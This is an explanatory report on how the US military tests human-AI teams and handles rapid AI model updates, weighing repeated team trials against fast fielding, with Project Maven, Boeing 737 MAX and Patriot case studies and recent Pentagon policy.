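# Team trials and rapid software updates in military AI

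## What a team trial measures, and how updates overtake it

Many military AI systems sort, flag or recommend, and a person decides what to do with the output. Testers therefore judge some of these systems on *joint performance*, which is how well operators and the system do a mission task together, as distinct from the model's accuracy on its own. They measure it in a *team trial*, in which representative operators use the system on realistic tasks and testers score the combined result.

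Such trials are slow, and the largest have run for years. By contrast, *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes weapon systems that can receive new code or new AI models in hours, days or weeks. The combination of people and model that was tested may no longer exist when the results come out. Any military that updates its software quickly has this problem, but the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) has published the fullest rules on it.

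### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical aid for image analysts as its example. Its model scans overhead images, scores each object on how closely it resembles a military vehicle, and flags those that score above a set threshold. An analyst either accepts the flag, which sends a report onward, or checks it by hand at full resolution. Checking takes time, so the analyst cannot check every flag.

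A hypothetical example shows why the pairing of analyst and model matters. In one shift, the model raises 1,000 flags, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The analyst has time to check 200 of them, and a check always reveals whether a flag is right. An analyst who picks flags at random will catch about 20 of the wrong ones and pass on the other 80. An analyst who has learned from months of use that the model errs mostly on farm machinery and in images with long shadows might focus the checks there, catch 90 of the wrong flags and pass on 10. In both cases 90% of the model's flags are right, but the first analyst passes on eight times as many false reports.

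The experienced analyst has learned the model's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. A test of the model alone doesn't measure that knowledge, or what the analyst does with the unflagged parts of an image, where the model may have missed a vehicle and a busy analyst may have stopped looking.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" (roughly, trust that matches how reliable the system is) among the things to test early to avoid costly rework later. How well a person and a model perform together matters when the person acts on the model's output, and most of all when there is too little time to verify it. Software that sorts maintenance records overnight, with nobody reviewing the output, doesn't need a team trial.

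### What happens in a trial

American military testing has two parts. According to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, and operational testing checks whether it meets its operational intent. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, defines both more fully. Developmental testing runs throughout design and covers components, integration and compliance with the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system, in the environment where they would use it and under conditions as close as possible to combat.

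For aircraft, developmental and operational testing have traditionally been separate phases. A design that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the field. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major weapon programme from going beyond low-rate production before initial operational testing.

A team trial is a form of operational testing, but it is narrower than a full operational test, which also covers matters such as whether a system can survive a cyberattack. It may be part of a full test or a separate, smaller event. Either way, it needs the following.

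*Test and Evaluation Chapter 5*, the Department of Defense's guidance on testing software, calls for data from operators and units who took no part in the development testing or in defining the software. People who have worked closely with the developers know quirks that ordinary users do not. Crews also need training before the trial, since a new capability usually requires new tactics and procedures. This training often ends in an exercise, where testers can collect data.

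**Realistic scenarios.** The trial should cover the whole task, using equipment and data that resemble those in the field. For the vehicle aid, this means a normal workload and a normal mix of images, most of them empty. If half the images contained a tank, the analysts would soon expect tanks, and their scores would be a poor measure of how they perform when tanks are rare.

A team trial needs a comparison condition. Suppose analysts using an AI aid find 85% of the vehicles in a set of images. Whether the aid helped depends on what they would have found without it, so the same analysts also work through a matched set by hand or with their previous software. The Pentagon has a related requirement, an annual "value assessment" in which sponsors and users judge whether software has been worth the money. Under Department of Defense guidance, a proper assessment needs baseline data from the old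 system, preferably collected before development of the new one begins. For a model update, the natural comparison is the previous version, used by people who are accustomed to it.

In the example, testers would score the analyst and the software together, counting vehicles found, false reports sent onward and minutes per image. They would also want to know how often analysts overruled a correct flag or accepted a wrong one, to see where a poor joint score comes from.

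### What makes it slow and costly

The broadest cost figures come from *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011), by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Across 76 programmes, operational testing cost on average 0.654% of acquisition spending, and only seven programmes needed more than 1.51%. On a $500 million programme, the average share would be about $3.3 million. Small programmes spent a larger share on it. Expendable test articles, such as missiles, and the hire of test ranges also raised the share.

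These numbers are old, they come from an office with an interest in showing that testing is cheap, and they cover programmes that ran the big operational test only once. A programme that released monthly updates and repeated an average-sized campaign for each one would spend nearly 8% of its acquisition cost on testing every year (12 × 0.654%). That is an upper limit, because nobody would rerun the whole campaign for a retrained image model, but it shows why a cost that looks trivial for a ship can look prohibitive for software.

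Time is the harder constraint. DOT&E described the initial operational test of the F-35 fighter as a multi-year programme, and the office's director signed the final report only in early 2024. Part of the delay arose because the scenarios called for dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in open air. The programme therefore needed a simulator, whose builders abandoned their first design and started again. By the time the simulator worked, according to Schmidt and colleagues, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. Simple equipment can also take years to test. The US Army spent six years and $10 million testing camouflage patterns, a sum that DVIDS's *How much testing is enough?* put at 0.167% of the programme's life-cycle cost.

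However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined disputes in which the armed services thought DOT&E was demanding too much testing. It found that many ended in DOT&E's favour with limited effects on cost and schedule, but that the actual or potential effects were considerable for three programmes (a destroyer, an aircraft carrier and the F-35).

A trial of the vehicle aid would need no ships or missiles, but it would need working analysts, who must be released from their duties and trained, and a stock of images whose true contents are known. With too few analysts, differences in skill or a good or bad day for two or three of them could hide the effect of the software. If the aid feeds other services' systems, the testers may want a joint exercise, but Schmidt and colleagues report that large joint tests are expensive, hard to organise and often the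 first to be cut when a schedule slips.

### How a retrained model reaches its users

The old sequence of two test phases relied on the design staying the same. Developers of military software increasingly use *DevSecOps*, a way of building software in which development, security checks and release form one continuous, largely automated cycle. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) describes the cycle from planning and building through test, release and deployment to monitoring in use, which informs the next round of planning. Users get small increments often instead of one large delivery.

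The Pentagon has a purchasing route for rapid software updates, the *software acquisition pathway*. A programme on it must deliver its first usable capability within a year of committing the funds, and new capability at least once a year after that. The Pentagon encourages more frequent releases where practical.

Machine learning adds its own reason for frequent change. Developers do not write out the rules by which a model recognises a vehicle. They fit its *weights*, the numerical parameters inside it, to a large set of labelled examples, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. When the model meets something absent from those examples, the usual remedy is to add examples and fit the weights again. For the vehicle aid, a retrained version would pass through roughly these steps, which combine the National Academies' account of the machine-learning cycle with the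 Pentagon's guidance on software:

1. Systems in the field record images, including those on which the aid did badly, and send them back. The National Academies point out that platforms need special equipment for this and that forward units often lack the bandwidth. Some may have to retrain and test models on the spot, in which case two units could for a while be running different versions.
2. Trained labellers mark the vehicles in the new images, and developers retrain the model.
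3. Developers score the new version on images that they kept out of the training set, covering both old and new conditions.
4. The software team builds the release and runs automated checks. These include *regression testing*, which means rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working.
5. Testers assemble the whole system, with its links to other systems, and run missions through it from end to end.
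6. A government team runs a release test with actual users, and the operations staff look for faults that arise only in the real computing environment.
7. Operational testers run whatever trial the release requires. The first version for real use gets an initial operational test, and the amount for later ones depends on an assessment of risk.
8. The release goes out, and the programme watches error reports, help-desk calls and system logs.

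Automation has not shortened these steps equally. On Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to imagery, one developer cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. The National Academies add that such tools still measured only the accuracy of models in isolation. Step 3 can take as little as an afternoon, while step 7 still can't start until 20 analysts are free for a fortnight. The Pentagon's AI testing guidebook lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from any particular test, and a trial with people in it is the hardest test for a programme to repeat.

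### What can change, and what can change by itself

"Update" can refer to a release that includes a *model update*, meaning any change to a fielded model, or to one that changes only the software and procedures around the model.

| Change | What the developers do | Effect on the hypothetical vehicle aid |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt code, same weights | Patch or recompile the software and leave the model's parameters alone | The same flags on the same images, unless the rebuild has introduced a fault |
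| New decision threshold | Keep the weights and move the score at which a flag appears | More flags with more false alarms, or fewer flags with more misses |
| Retraining | Fit new weights, usually on additional data | Most flags stay the same, but some right ones may turn wrong and some wrong ones right |
| New object class | Add a category and usually retrain | The aid starts to flag mobile radars, and its handling of trucks may shift as well |
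| New interface | Change the display or the controls | The same flags, now in order of score, or with one button that accepts ten at once |
| Replaced model | Install a different design, perhaps from another supplier | Errors may turn up in quite different places |
| Wider role | Give the machine more of the task | High-scoring flags go onward without an analyst |

The amount of engineering in a change is a poor predictor of its effect on the team. Changing the threshold may mean editing one number in a settings file. Suppose lowering it raises the flags per shift from 1,000 to 1,600, of which 950 are right and 650 wrong. The aid now finds 50 more vehicles, but the analyst still has time for only 200 checks. Even if every flag checked were wrong, 450 false reports would go forward, compared with 10 or 80 before. Widening the aid's role can remove the human check on part of its output without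 any change to the model. A thorough rebuild of the code, by contrast, may take months and leave the analyst's work unchanged.

*Drift* is separate from all of these. It is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how well the model handles them, with no change to the model itself. An aid that did well in the autumn may start to miss things after snow falls, the enemy repaints its trucks, or a new sensor renders shadows differently. Because drift involves no release or new version number, a rule requiring a trial after every update would not apply. The National Academies treat it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions their training data did not represent.

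Drift complicates any argument for caution about updates. When conditions change after a trial, keeping the tested version in service does not keep the team's performance at the tested level. Retraining is the standard remedy, but it means the fielded system is no longer the one that was tested.

### How many versions pass during one trial

If a trial takes *L* days from the day the testers freeze the version to the day they report, and a new version comes out every *r* days, then about *L/r* new versions appear during the trial. The trial lengths and release intervals below are assumptions. A release every 360 days represents the pathway's annual minimum, and one every 7 days represents the faster end of the range Schmidt and colleagues describe.

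| Length of trial | Release every 360 days | Every 90 days | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 days | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 360 days | 1 | 4 | 12 | 51 |

If the ratio of trial length to release interval is 1 or more, the results describe a version that has already left service. At 0.5, they arrive halfway through the version's life and are of limited use. The ratio also gives the number of trials that would have to run at once to test every version. With monthly releases and a 90-day trial, three trials would always be running, each with its own set of analysts. A programme can instead hold each version back until its trial is over. Its users then receive only tested models, but each model is at least 90 days old when it reaches them.

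Official policy pushes towards the right-hand side of the table. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) directed its chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from commercial laboratories, so it may not cover a specialised vehicle detector. The 30 days are the maximum delay after each release, so a supplier that released four models a year would trigger four replacements. But all the work between public release and military use, including any team trial, has to fit into those 30 days. The memorandum also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers that the department must eliminate.

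Testing capacity has not kept up. The Pentagon has sharply cut the staff of DOT&E, and Schmidt and colleagues criticise it for doing so just when broader testing was most needed. A GAO audit published on 30 June 2026 found that the drive to field weapons faster risks outpacing DOT&E, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

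The military has to decide when an update needs a new team trial, and how far tests on the model alone and *field monitoring* (collecting data on a system in use to detect worsening performance) can replace one. One view is that every material change to the model should require a new trial, because the old one tested the team with a different version. Another is that the military should field updates quickly and correct them in use, because delay leaves crews with an outdated model and real use reveals faults that trials miss. A third is that the amount of testing should rise with the risk of each change, and that the military should set in advance the conditions that require a new team trial.

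## The case for testing the team again after each material model change

Those who want a new team trial after every material change to a model argue in four steps:

1. The military accepted a pair, the operators and the model together, because of their joint score.
2. The operators' habits, such as which flags they check and when they overrule the software, are fitted to the old model's errors.
3. A new model breaks that fit in ways nobody can list beforehand.
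4. The old score therefore doesn't cover the new pair, and only a new trial can produce one that does.

### What the military accepted

The Pentagon's own rules support treating the team, not just the software, as the thing being tested. Operational tests use trained operators, and under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the contractor's staff may take part only to the extent that they would in real missions. Neither rule would make much sense if the test concerned the software alone. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full report of the Air Force study, also judges systems in use by "how well the human team using that system performs their given tasks". Its measures of success include whether people and AI together outperform the previous version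 of the same combination.

A trial with 20 analysts can support accepting software that hundreds of others will use, because testers can choose the 20 to represent the rest. A sceptic could argue that if the result carries over to new people, it might also carry over to a new model. But testers have no representative sample of future models to justify that inference.

For software, the instruction's definition of the thing under test includes manuals, training and the helpdesk, which fits the idea of a pair. But it also includes the product roadmap and system upgrades, so a programme manager could argue against retesting on the grounds that the original acceptance already allowed for planned updates.

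### Habits fitted to the old model

According to the National Academies, users build confidence in a system continuously, based partly on its past performance and their familiarity with it. Nancy Cooke, who briefed the committee on human-AI teaming, suggested thinking of AI as "a teammate of a different species" and compared working with it to interacting with a pet. By that comparison, users given a better model would still have to get to know it, as a handler would with a better dog.

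In the earlier example, an experienced analyst passed on only 10 false reports by checking farm machinery and long shadows. Suppose developers then retrain the model to fix its errors on those images. Only 50 of 1,000 flags are now wrong, down from 100, but 45 of the 50 involve shipping containers. An analyst who still spends all 200 checks on farm machinery and shadows will catch 5 errors, fewer than the 10 or so that random checks would catch, and pass on the other 45. The model makes half as many errors, but the team passes on more than four times as many false reports because the analyst is relying on experience with the old model.

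These numbers are invented, and a later section examines experiments on whether real operators behave this way. The analyst would eventually notice the containers, so a trial on the first day after an update would measure something different from a trial after a month of practice. Anyone who calls for a new trial has to say which of the two should count. The argument is also weaker for operators who have barely used the old model, because they have few habits to unlearn.

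### Changes nobody can list

According to the National Academies, a model's performance could change significantly with every update, and many models fail in unintuitive ways when their data are noisy or corrupted. Theory does not yet explain this behaviour well. Performance is even harder to predict when people work with the model. The National Academies committee warns that joint cognitive systems, in which a person and a machine share a task through constant interaction, can have "subtle mismatches between human and computer capabilities" that are difficult to anticipate and simulate.

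That warning applies to some systems more than others. The committee's example of a joint cognitive system is a pilot with an aircraft. The National Academies put Project Maven, the closest real counterpart to the vehicle aid, in a different category, in which people work with the system through a fixed interface. An analyst who can only accept or check a flag has fewer ways to miscoordinate with the software than a pilot who trades control with the aircraft.

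Maven nevertheless offers a good example of an update that surprised its testers. In 2019–2020, the team tested a later version of a computer-vision model that was already in the field. Every earlier update had improved steadily on all measures, but this one scored worse than its predecessor, and further testing with more data gave the same result. Although users needed the update immediately, the team held it back until someone could explain the scores, rather than field it on the assumption that the tests were at fault. The supplier had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had delivered the version without testing it enough. The model was improved and retested before it was fielded.

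This supports independent testing of every update, since neither the supplier's assurances nor the record of earlier updates was a reliable guide. It is weaker evidence for team trials, because the committee describes a drop in the model's test scores, and nothing in its account suggests that testers needed analysts in the loop to find it. The harder case for a programme is an update that improves the model's scores but makes the team perform worse.

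### Does the old result become worthless?

The Pentagon's instruction requires testers who reuse data from earlier events to review whether later hardware or software changes have "inadvertently affected" data they had previously approved. But it also encourages statistical methods that combine evidence from successive tests, such as Bayesian inference, in which testers start from what they already know and revise it as new data arrive. This suggests a weaker version of the fourth step, in which the old trial still counts as some evidence and the new one can be smaller. How much smaller depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one, which is disputed.

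Also, the step shows only that nobody has measured the new team, not that it is worse. The case for retesting therefore depends on who should bear the burden of proof, and the burden is heavier when a mistake could kill someone.

### Who comes close to this view

DOT&E recommended operational testing before the military fields a "substantive update" to an AI capability in mission-critical or safety-critical systems, especially those that can produce lethal effects or lead directly to them. The National Academies committee agreed that such systems "must be operationally tested before the new version is fielded operationally".

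Neither position calls for a full team trial after every material change. Both cover only critical systems, and the committee has in mind a "mini-OT", a small operational test whose extent depends on the scope of the update. The committee wants testers who worked on the original model to run this test, and it expects later versions to need less testing than early ones. It also allows testers to use a *digital twin* (a digital counterpart of the real system) or a similar simulation.

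That last concession is in tension with the committee's own warning about mismatches that are hard to simulate. A simulator used by real analysts could still reveal them. If a model of their behavior replaced the analysts, programmers would have to build in the analysts' habits, and the simulator could reveal only mismatches that someone had already thought of. The committee doesn't say which kind it means, but only a simulator with real analysts would address the concern behind this view.

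### What the law requires

US law is strictest before full production. The statute on operational testing keeps major programmes at low-rate production until the initial test is complete, and the Department of Defense instruction also requires DOT&E to have sent its report to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress. A programme has to meet these requirements only once, so retraining the model a year later doesn't trigger them again.

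Many AI aids would not face that requirement anyway. As the National Academies note, Pentagon policy does not treat programmes on the software acquisition pathway as major defence acquisition programmes. The 2024 instruction still requires an initial operational test before they are fielded, but the Pentagon can change its own rule without Congress.

After the initial test, the instruction provides for *follow-on operational testing* to evaluate how a system's effectiveness has changed because of modifications, worsening performance, or a new environment, mission or threat. This testing should be "more dynamic" for AI-enabled systems, but the instruction does not set a number of tests or identify any kind of model update that requires one. DoD Manuals 5000.96 and 5000.101 cover software and AI in more detail. Follow-on testing generally does not apply to programmes on the urgent or middle-tier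 pathways, which exist to field equipment quickly.

The Pentagon is stricter about connections between systems. Before the military fields any upgrade to an existing capability, the instruction requires certification that the system can exchange data with others. Programmes should automate that certification as far as they can, which is much easier when testing a data link than when testing a team of analysts.

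The Department of Defense has a separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires rigorous verification and realistic developmental and operational testing, along with established training and tactics. If the software changes after initial operational testing, developers must run regression tests to check that its critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state then needs its own testing, and the whole weapon may need another operational test.

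These clauses come closer than the statute to a rule about updates, but it is unclear how well they fit machine learning. An operating state is easy to identify in conventional software, where "searching", "tracking" and "engaging" might each be one. Retraining could keep the same states but change which objects move the weapon from searching to tracking. On a narrow reading, no state is new, so regression tests might be enough. On a broader reading, a state in which the weapon behaves differently is a revised state and needs testing. Under either reading, the clauses do not automatically require a trial with operators.

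The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The vehicle aid, which only sends reports, would probably fall outside it, even if someone later used those reports to choose targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, so that boundary is contested. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Those 90 days ended in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 clauses should first check whether a new text has replaced them.

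### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, is the best-known civil case of automation that gained authority late in development. It pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and the pilots' manual did not explain it. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

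Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, that failure also set off other warnings, which competed for the crews' attention. An international panel convened by the US aviation regulator found that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

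MCAS did not learn, which limits the analogy. Engineers could state exactly what had changed, down to the number of degrees, so the case doesn't support the claim that nobody can list the effects of an update. Airline pilots also hadn't formed habits around an earlier version that the new one could disrupt. The National Academies cite the crashes as an example of poor human-system design, which is a broader failing than a missed retest. Repeating the same simulator test after the change would again have left out the sensor failure.

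The Boeing case is more relevant to changes in a machine's role than to retraining. If the vehicle aid starts forwarding high-scoring flags without an analyst, its developers have widened its authority much as Boeing did. The US military expects such changes. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A trial in which people initiated every action would reveal little about how well they monitor a machine that initiates actions itself.

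### What counts as material

The main objection is that, unless someone defines "material", every patch qualifies and no update ships. DOT&E's word "substantive" has the same problem. On Maven, testers based the amount of testing on the "breadth and depth" of the changes, but others can't tell from that phrase how to make the same judgement. The National Academies warn that treating requirements for AI like those for hardware is likely to cause unnecessary delay. One speaker told the committee that a delayed flight test had held up the planned rapid testing of an AI capability on the same aircraft.

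A material change is best defined by its effect on the operator's work, however much engineering it involved. Before each release, testers could run the old and new versions on the same stored images. If the flags and scores are identical, and the display, speed and division of labour haven't changed, the release needs no team trial. Most security patches would meet these conditions. Any other release would count as a material change unless programme managers could show why it shouldn't. There is a precedent in hardware, where the Pentagon requires programmes to report major manufacturing changes that may affect a system's performance in operations, so that testers can decide whether to change their plans.

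This keeps patches from holding up the trial queue, but it doesn't settle what to do about retraining, which almost always changes some outputs. A programme that retrains every month would need a trial every month. It could exempt small changes, such as those that alter fewer than 1% of flags. On a shift with 1,000 flags, that would allow up to nine to change. Those nine might make no difference if they were scattered, but they could matter a great deal if they all involved one type of missile launcher that analysts had stopped checking because the old model never got it wrong. To tell these cases apart, testers need to know the analysts' habits, which they usually learn by watching analysts at work.

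Small changes also add up. Twelve monthly updates that each alter 0.9% of flags could together alter more than 10%, even though no single update reaches the limit. Testers can account for this by comparing each release with the last version that went through a team trial, rather than with the previous release.

A definition based on model changes also misses some changes in the team. The National Academies expect machines to take on more of the work as people grow more confident in them, so the division of labour can shift without a software update. An analyst who checked 200 flags a shift in the spring may check only 50 by the autumn. Anyone who thinks acceptance applies to the analyst and the software together should want a new trial then too, even though the software has not changed.

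## The case for fielding updates quickly and correcting them in use

Holding an update back for a trial also does harm, because crews meanwhile go on using the old version. Those who favour speed think this usually does more harm than skipping the trial. They would field an update once it has passed automated checks, monitor it in use, and correct or withdraw it if it goes wrong.

### What waiting costs

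Suppose the enemy learns that the vehicle aid is good at finding trucks and starts draping them in netting, and the aid gets worse that week. Developers can retrain it on pictures of netting within days, but if a 90-day trial follows, analysts will spend that time missing trucks the new version would have found, some of which may carry rockets. By the end of the trial, the enemy may have switched to decoys, and the programme will field a model tested against netting instead.

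Real use also tests an update more heavily than a trial does. If 280 analysts across the force each work one shift a day, they complete as many shifts in a day as 20 analysts do in a 14-day trial, and they face a real opponent who is trying to fool them. The trial's one advantage is that testers know what is in each image, whereas an analyst in the field who misses a truck may never find out. If an update performs badly and someone notices, the programme can restore the previous version far more easily than it could rebuild an aircraft.

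Institutions may also count the harm from a bad update differently from the harm caused by delay. A bad update leads to an incident report that includes the version number, but vehicles missed while a better model awaits testing are seldom reported. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to test for too long.

Much of the case for rapid updates depends on how fast opponents adapt. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 set the aim of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt", but gave no figure for how fast that is. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports a different argument from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He told journalists that the leading commercial model changes every month, perhaps every week, and that relying on one that had fallen behind would leave troops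 worse off. But a model doesn't get worse at finding trucks when a competitor releases a better one, so crews who keep it only miss an improvement. A rushed update is easier to justify when the enemy has changed tactics, because crews then lose performance they used to have.

### Weighing delay against a bad update

Suppose a programme can field an update today or test it first for *D* days. Let *p* be the chance that the update makes the team worse, *g* the harm that a good update would prevent each day, *h* the extra harm that a bad one would do each day, and *t* the number of days before someone notices and restores the old version. If the trial catches every bad update, the expected costs are:

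- waiting: (1 − *p*) × *g* × *D*
- fielding at once: *p* × *h* × *t*

The vehicle aid example assumes that one update in ten makes the team worse. The team finds 10 more vehicles a day with a good update and misses 30 more with a bad one, which the programme takes 14 days to notice. If the programme waits for a 90-day trial, the team misses an average of 0.9 × 10 × 90 = 810 vehicles per update, compared with 0.1 × 30 × 14 = 42 if it fields the update at once. The other rows of the table change one or two of these assumptions.

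| Situation | Expected cost of waiting (missed vehicles) | Expected cost of fielding at once (missed vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy has changed its camouflage, 90-day trial | 810 | 42 |
| Same, but a 14-day trial | 126 | 42 |
| Same, 14-day trial, and a bad update goes unnoticed for 60 days | 126 | 180 |
| Routine retraining that finds one more vehicle a day, 14-day trial | 13 | 42 |

In the first row, fielding the update quickly is better by a factor of 19, mostly because the trial is long and the update is badly needed. Holding the trial first is better in the last two rows, where the trial is short and either the benefit is small or the fault is hard to spot. Programmes rarely publish *p* or *t*, so both sides can choose values that suit them. Project Maven's testers caught a bad update in 2019–2020, which shows that *p* is above zero but not how large it is.

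The table also expresses all harm in missed vehicles, but a bad update might instead lead to a strike on civilians or friendly troops. The total harm from a bad update would have to equal 8,100 missed vehicles (810 ÷ 0.1) to reverse the result in the first row. An aid that only sends reports is unlikely to do that much damage in two weeks, but software that releases weapons might.

A programme can also field the update and start the trial on the same day, so that the trial limits how long a bad version can stay in use. In the third row, a 14-day trial started at fielding would cut the expected cost of fielding at once from 180 to 42. This helps only if a bad update does its damage gradually. If the first mistake could be a disaster, the trial has to come before fielding.

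### The Patriot at Dhahran

Militaries were updating software in wartime long before machine learning. The US Army's Patriot air defence system first faced Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The project office in Alabama modified the software six times during the conflict as crews and intelligence sources reported how Scuds flew, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Installing each update shut a unit down for at least one to two hours.

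One corrected version of the Patriot's software arrived a day late. To follow a missile, the Patriot's radar predicted where it would appear next and processed only signals from a small area around that point, called the range gate. The prediction used the missile's speed and the time from an internal clock that counted tenths of a second. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, but its 24-bit registers couldn't hold the exact result. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick, and it accumulated while the system ran. The range gate was off by about 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 hours, which was enough to put the target outside it, and 687 metres after 100 hours.

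Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, units mostly sat at fixed sites. GAO reconstructed what followed in February 1991:

- **11 February:** The project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours of continuous running.
- **16 February:** It released software that corrected the error.
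- **21 February:** It warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that meant, and told them that a software change was on its way.
- **25 February:** A battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.
- **26 February:** The corrected software reached Dhahran.

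Use in the field exposed a fault that the designers had missed, and developers fixed it in five days, finishing on 16 February, much as advocates of speed would hope. The software then took ten days to arrive, which Army officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Dhahran therefore supports delivering fixes faster, but it gives no reason to skip testing them.

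The crews could have kept the error small without new software by turning the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. The project office didn't tell them to do this because officials presumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the error to matter. Officials also hadn't used the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail, although the calculation is simple. At a rate of 20% every 8 hours, the shift reaches 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours.

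Learning from use also depended on keeping records. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach external ones for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, which is why the warning came from Israel. An endurance test before the war would also have found the fault, but someone would have had to think of leaving a mobile system switched on in one place for days. The Army ran such a test after the war.

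### What American policy asks of testing

The Pentagon has largely adopted the case for speed. In November 2025, announcing an overhaul of how the department buys weapons, Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Military Times reports that he also called speed of delivery the organising principle. These statements set priorities but no rule for testing. Hegseth also treats the two risks as a simple exchange, though a bad update raises operational risk as well.

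In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War makes the same judgement about AI, telling staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy's 30-day rule for new models requires only a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" deployment in that time, so a programme could receive a model on time and still test it for longer.

The strategy also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive the initial operational test that the law requires of major programmes, but it appears able to waive the initial test for software-pathway programmes and follow-on testing after modifications. The strategy sets no minimum test for a new model. It orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning, and calls for measures of usage, speed of deployment and effect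 on the mission. Measures of mission effect could include joint performance if the chief AI office chose to measure it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) tells agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for this. A roadmap due within 90 days was to include an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

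The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to replace the model behind a military tool on its own, as it might for an ordinary customer. The government could ask for a trial before approving a change, but the memorandum doesn't require one.

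A later instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, is more specific about testing the model. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department must assess the risks of an AI-enabled capability for its particular use, verify before deployment that its performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor them continuously in operation. A human must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A programme could meet all these requirements by testing only the model.

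### Whether the 30-day rule has worked

The target is easiest to check on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models for unclassified work, where the record is mixed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash appeared on the portal the same day it went on sale, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications. Gemini 3.1 Pro took longer. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) dates its addition to 27 April 2026, and Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) describes several weeks in preview beforehand. Whether it met the target depends on whether a preview counts as deployment.

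Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that in June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be on the portal in early July. It arrived late, on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok. Users got version 5.4 of OpenAI's model when 5.6 was the latest, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. An official nevertheless described the department as moving at "wartime speed".

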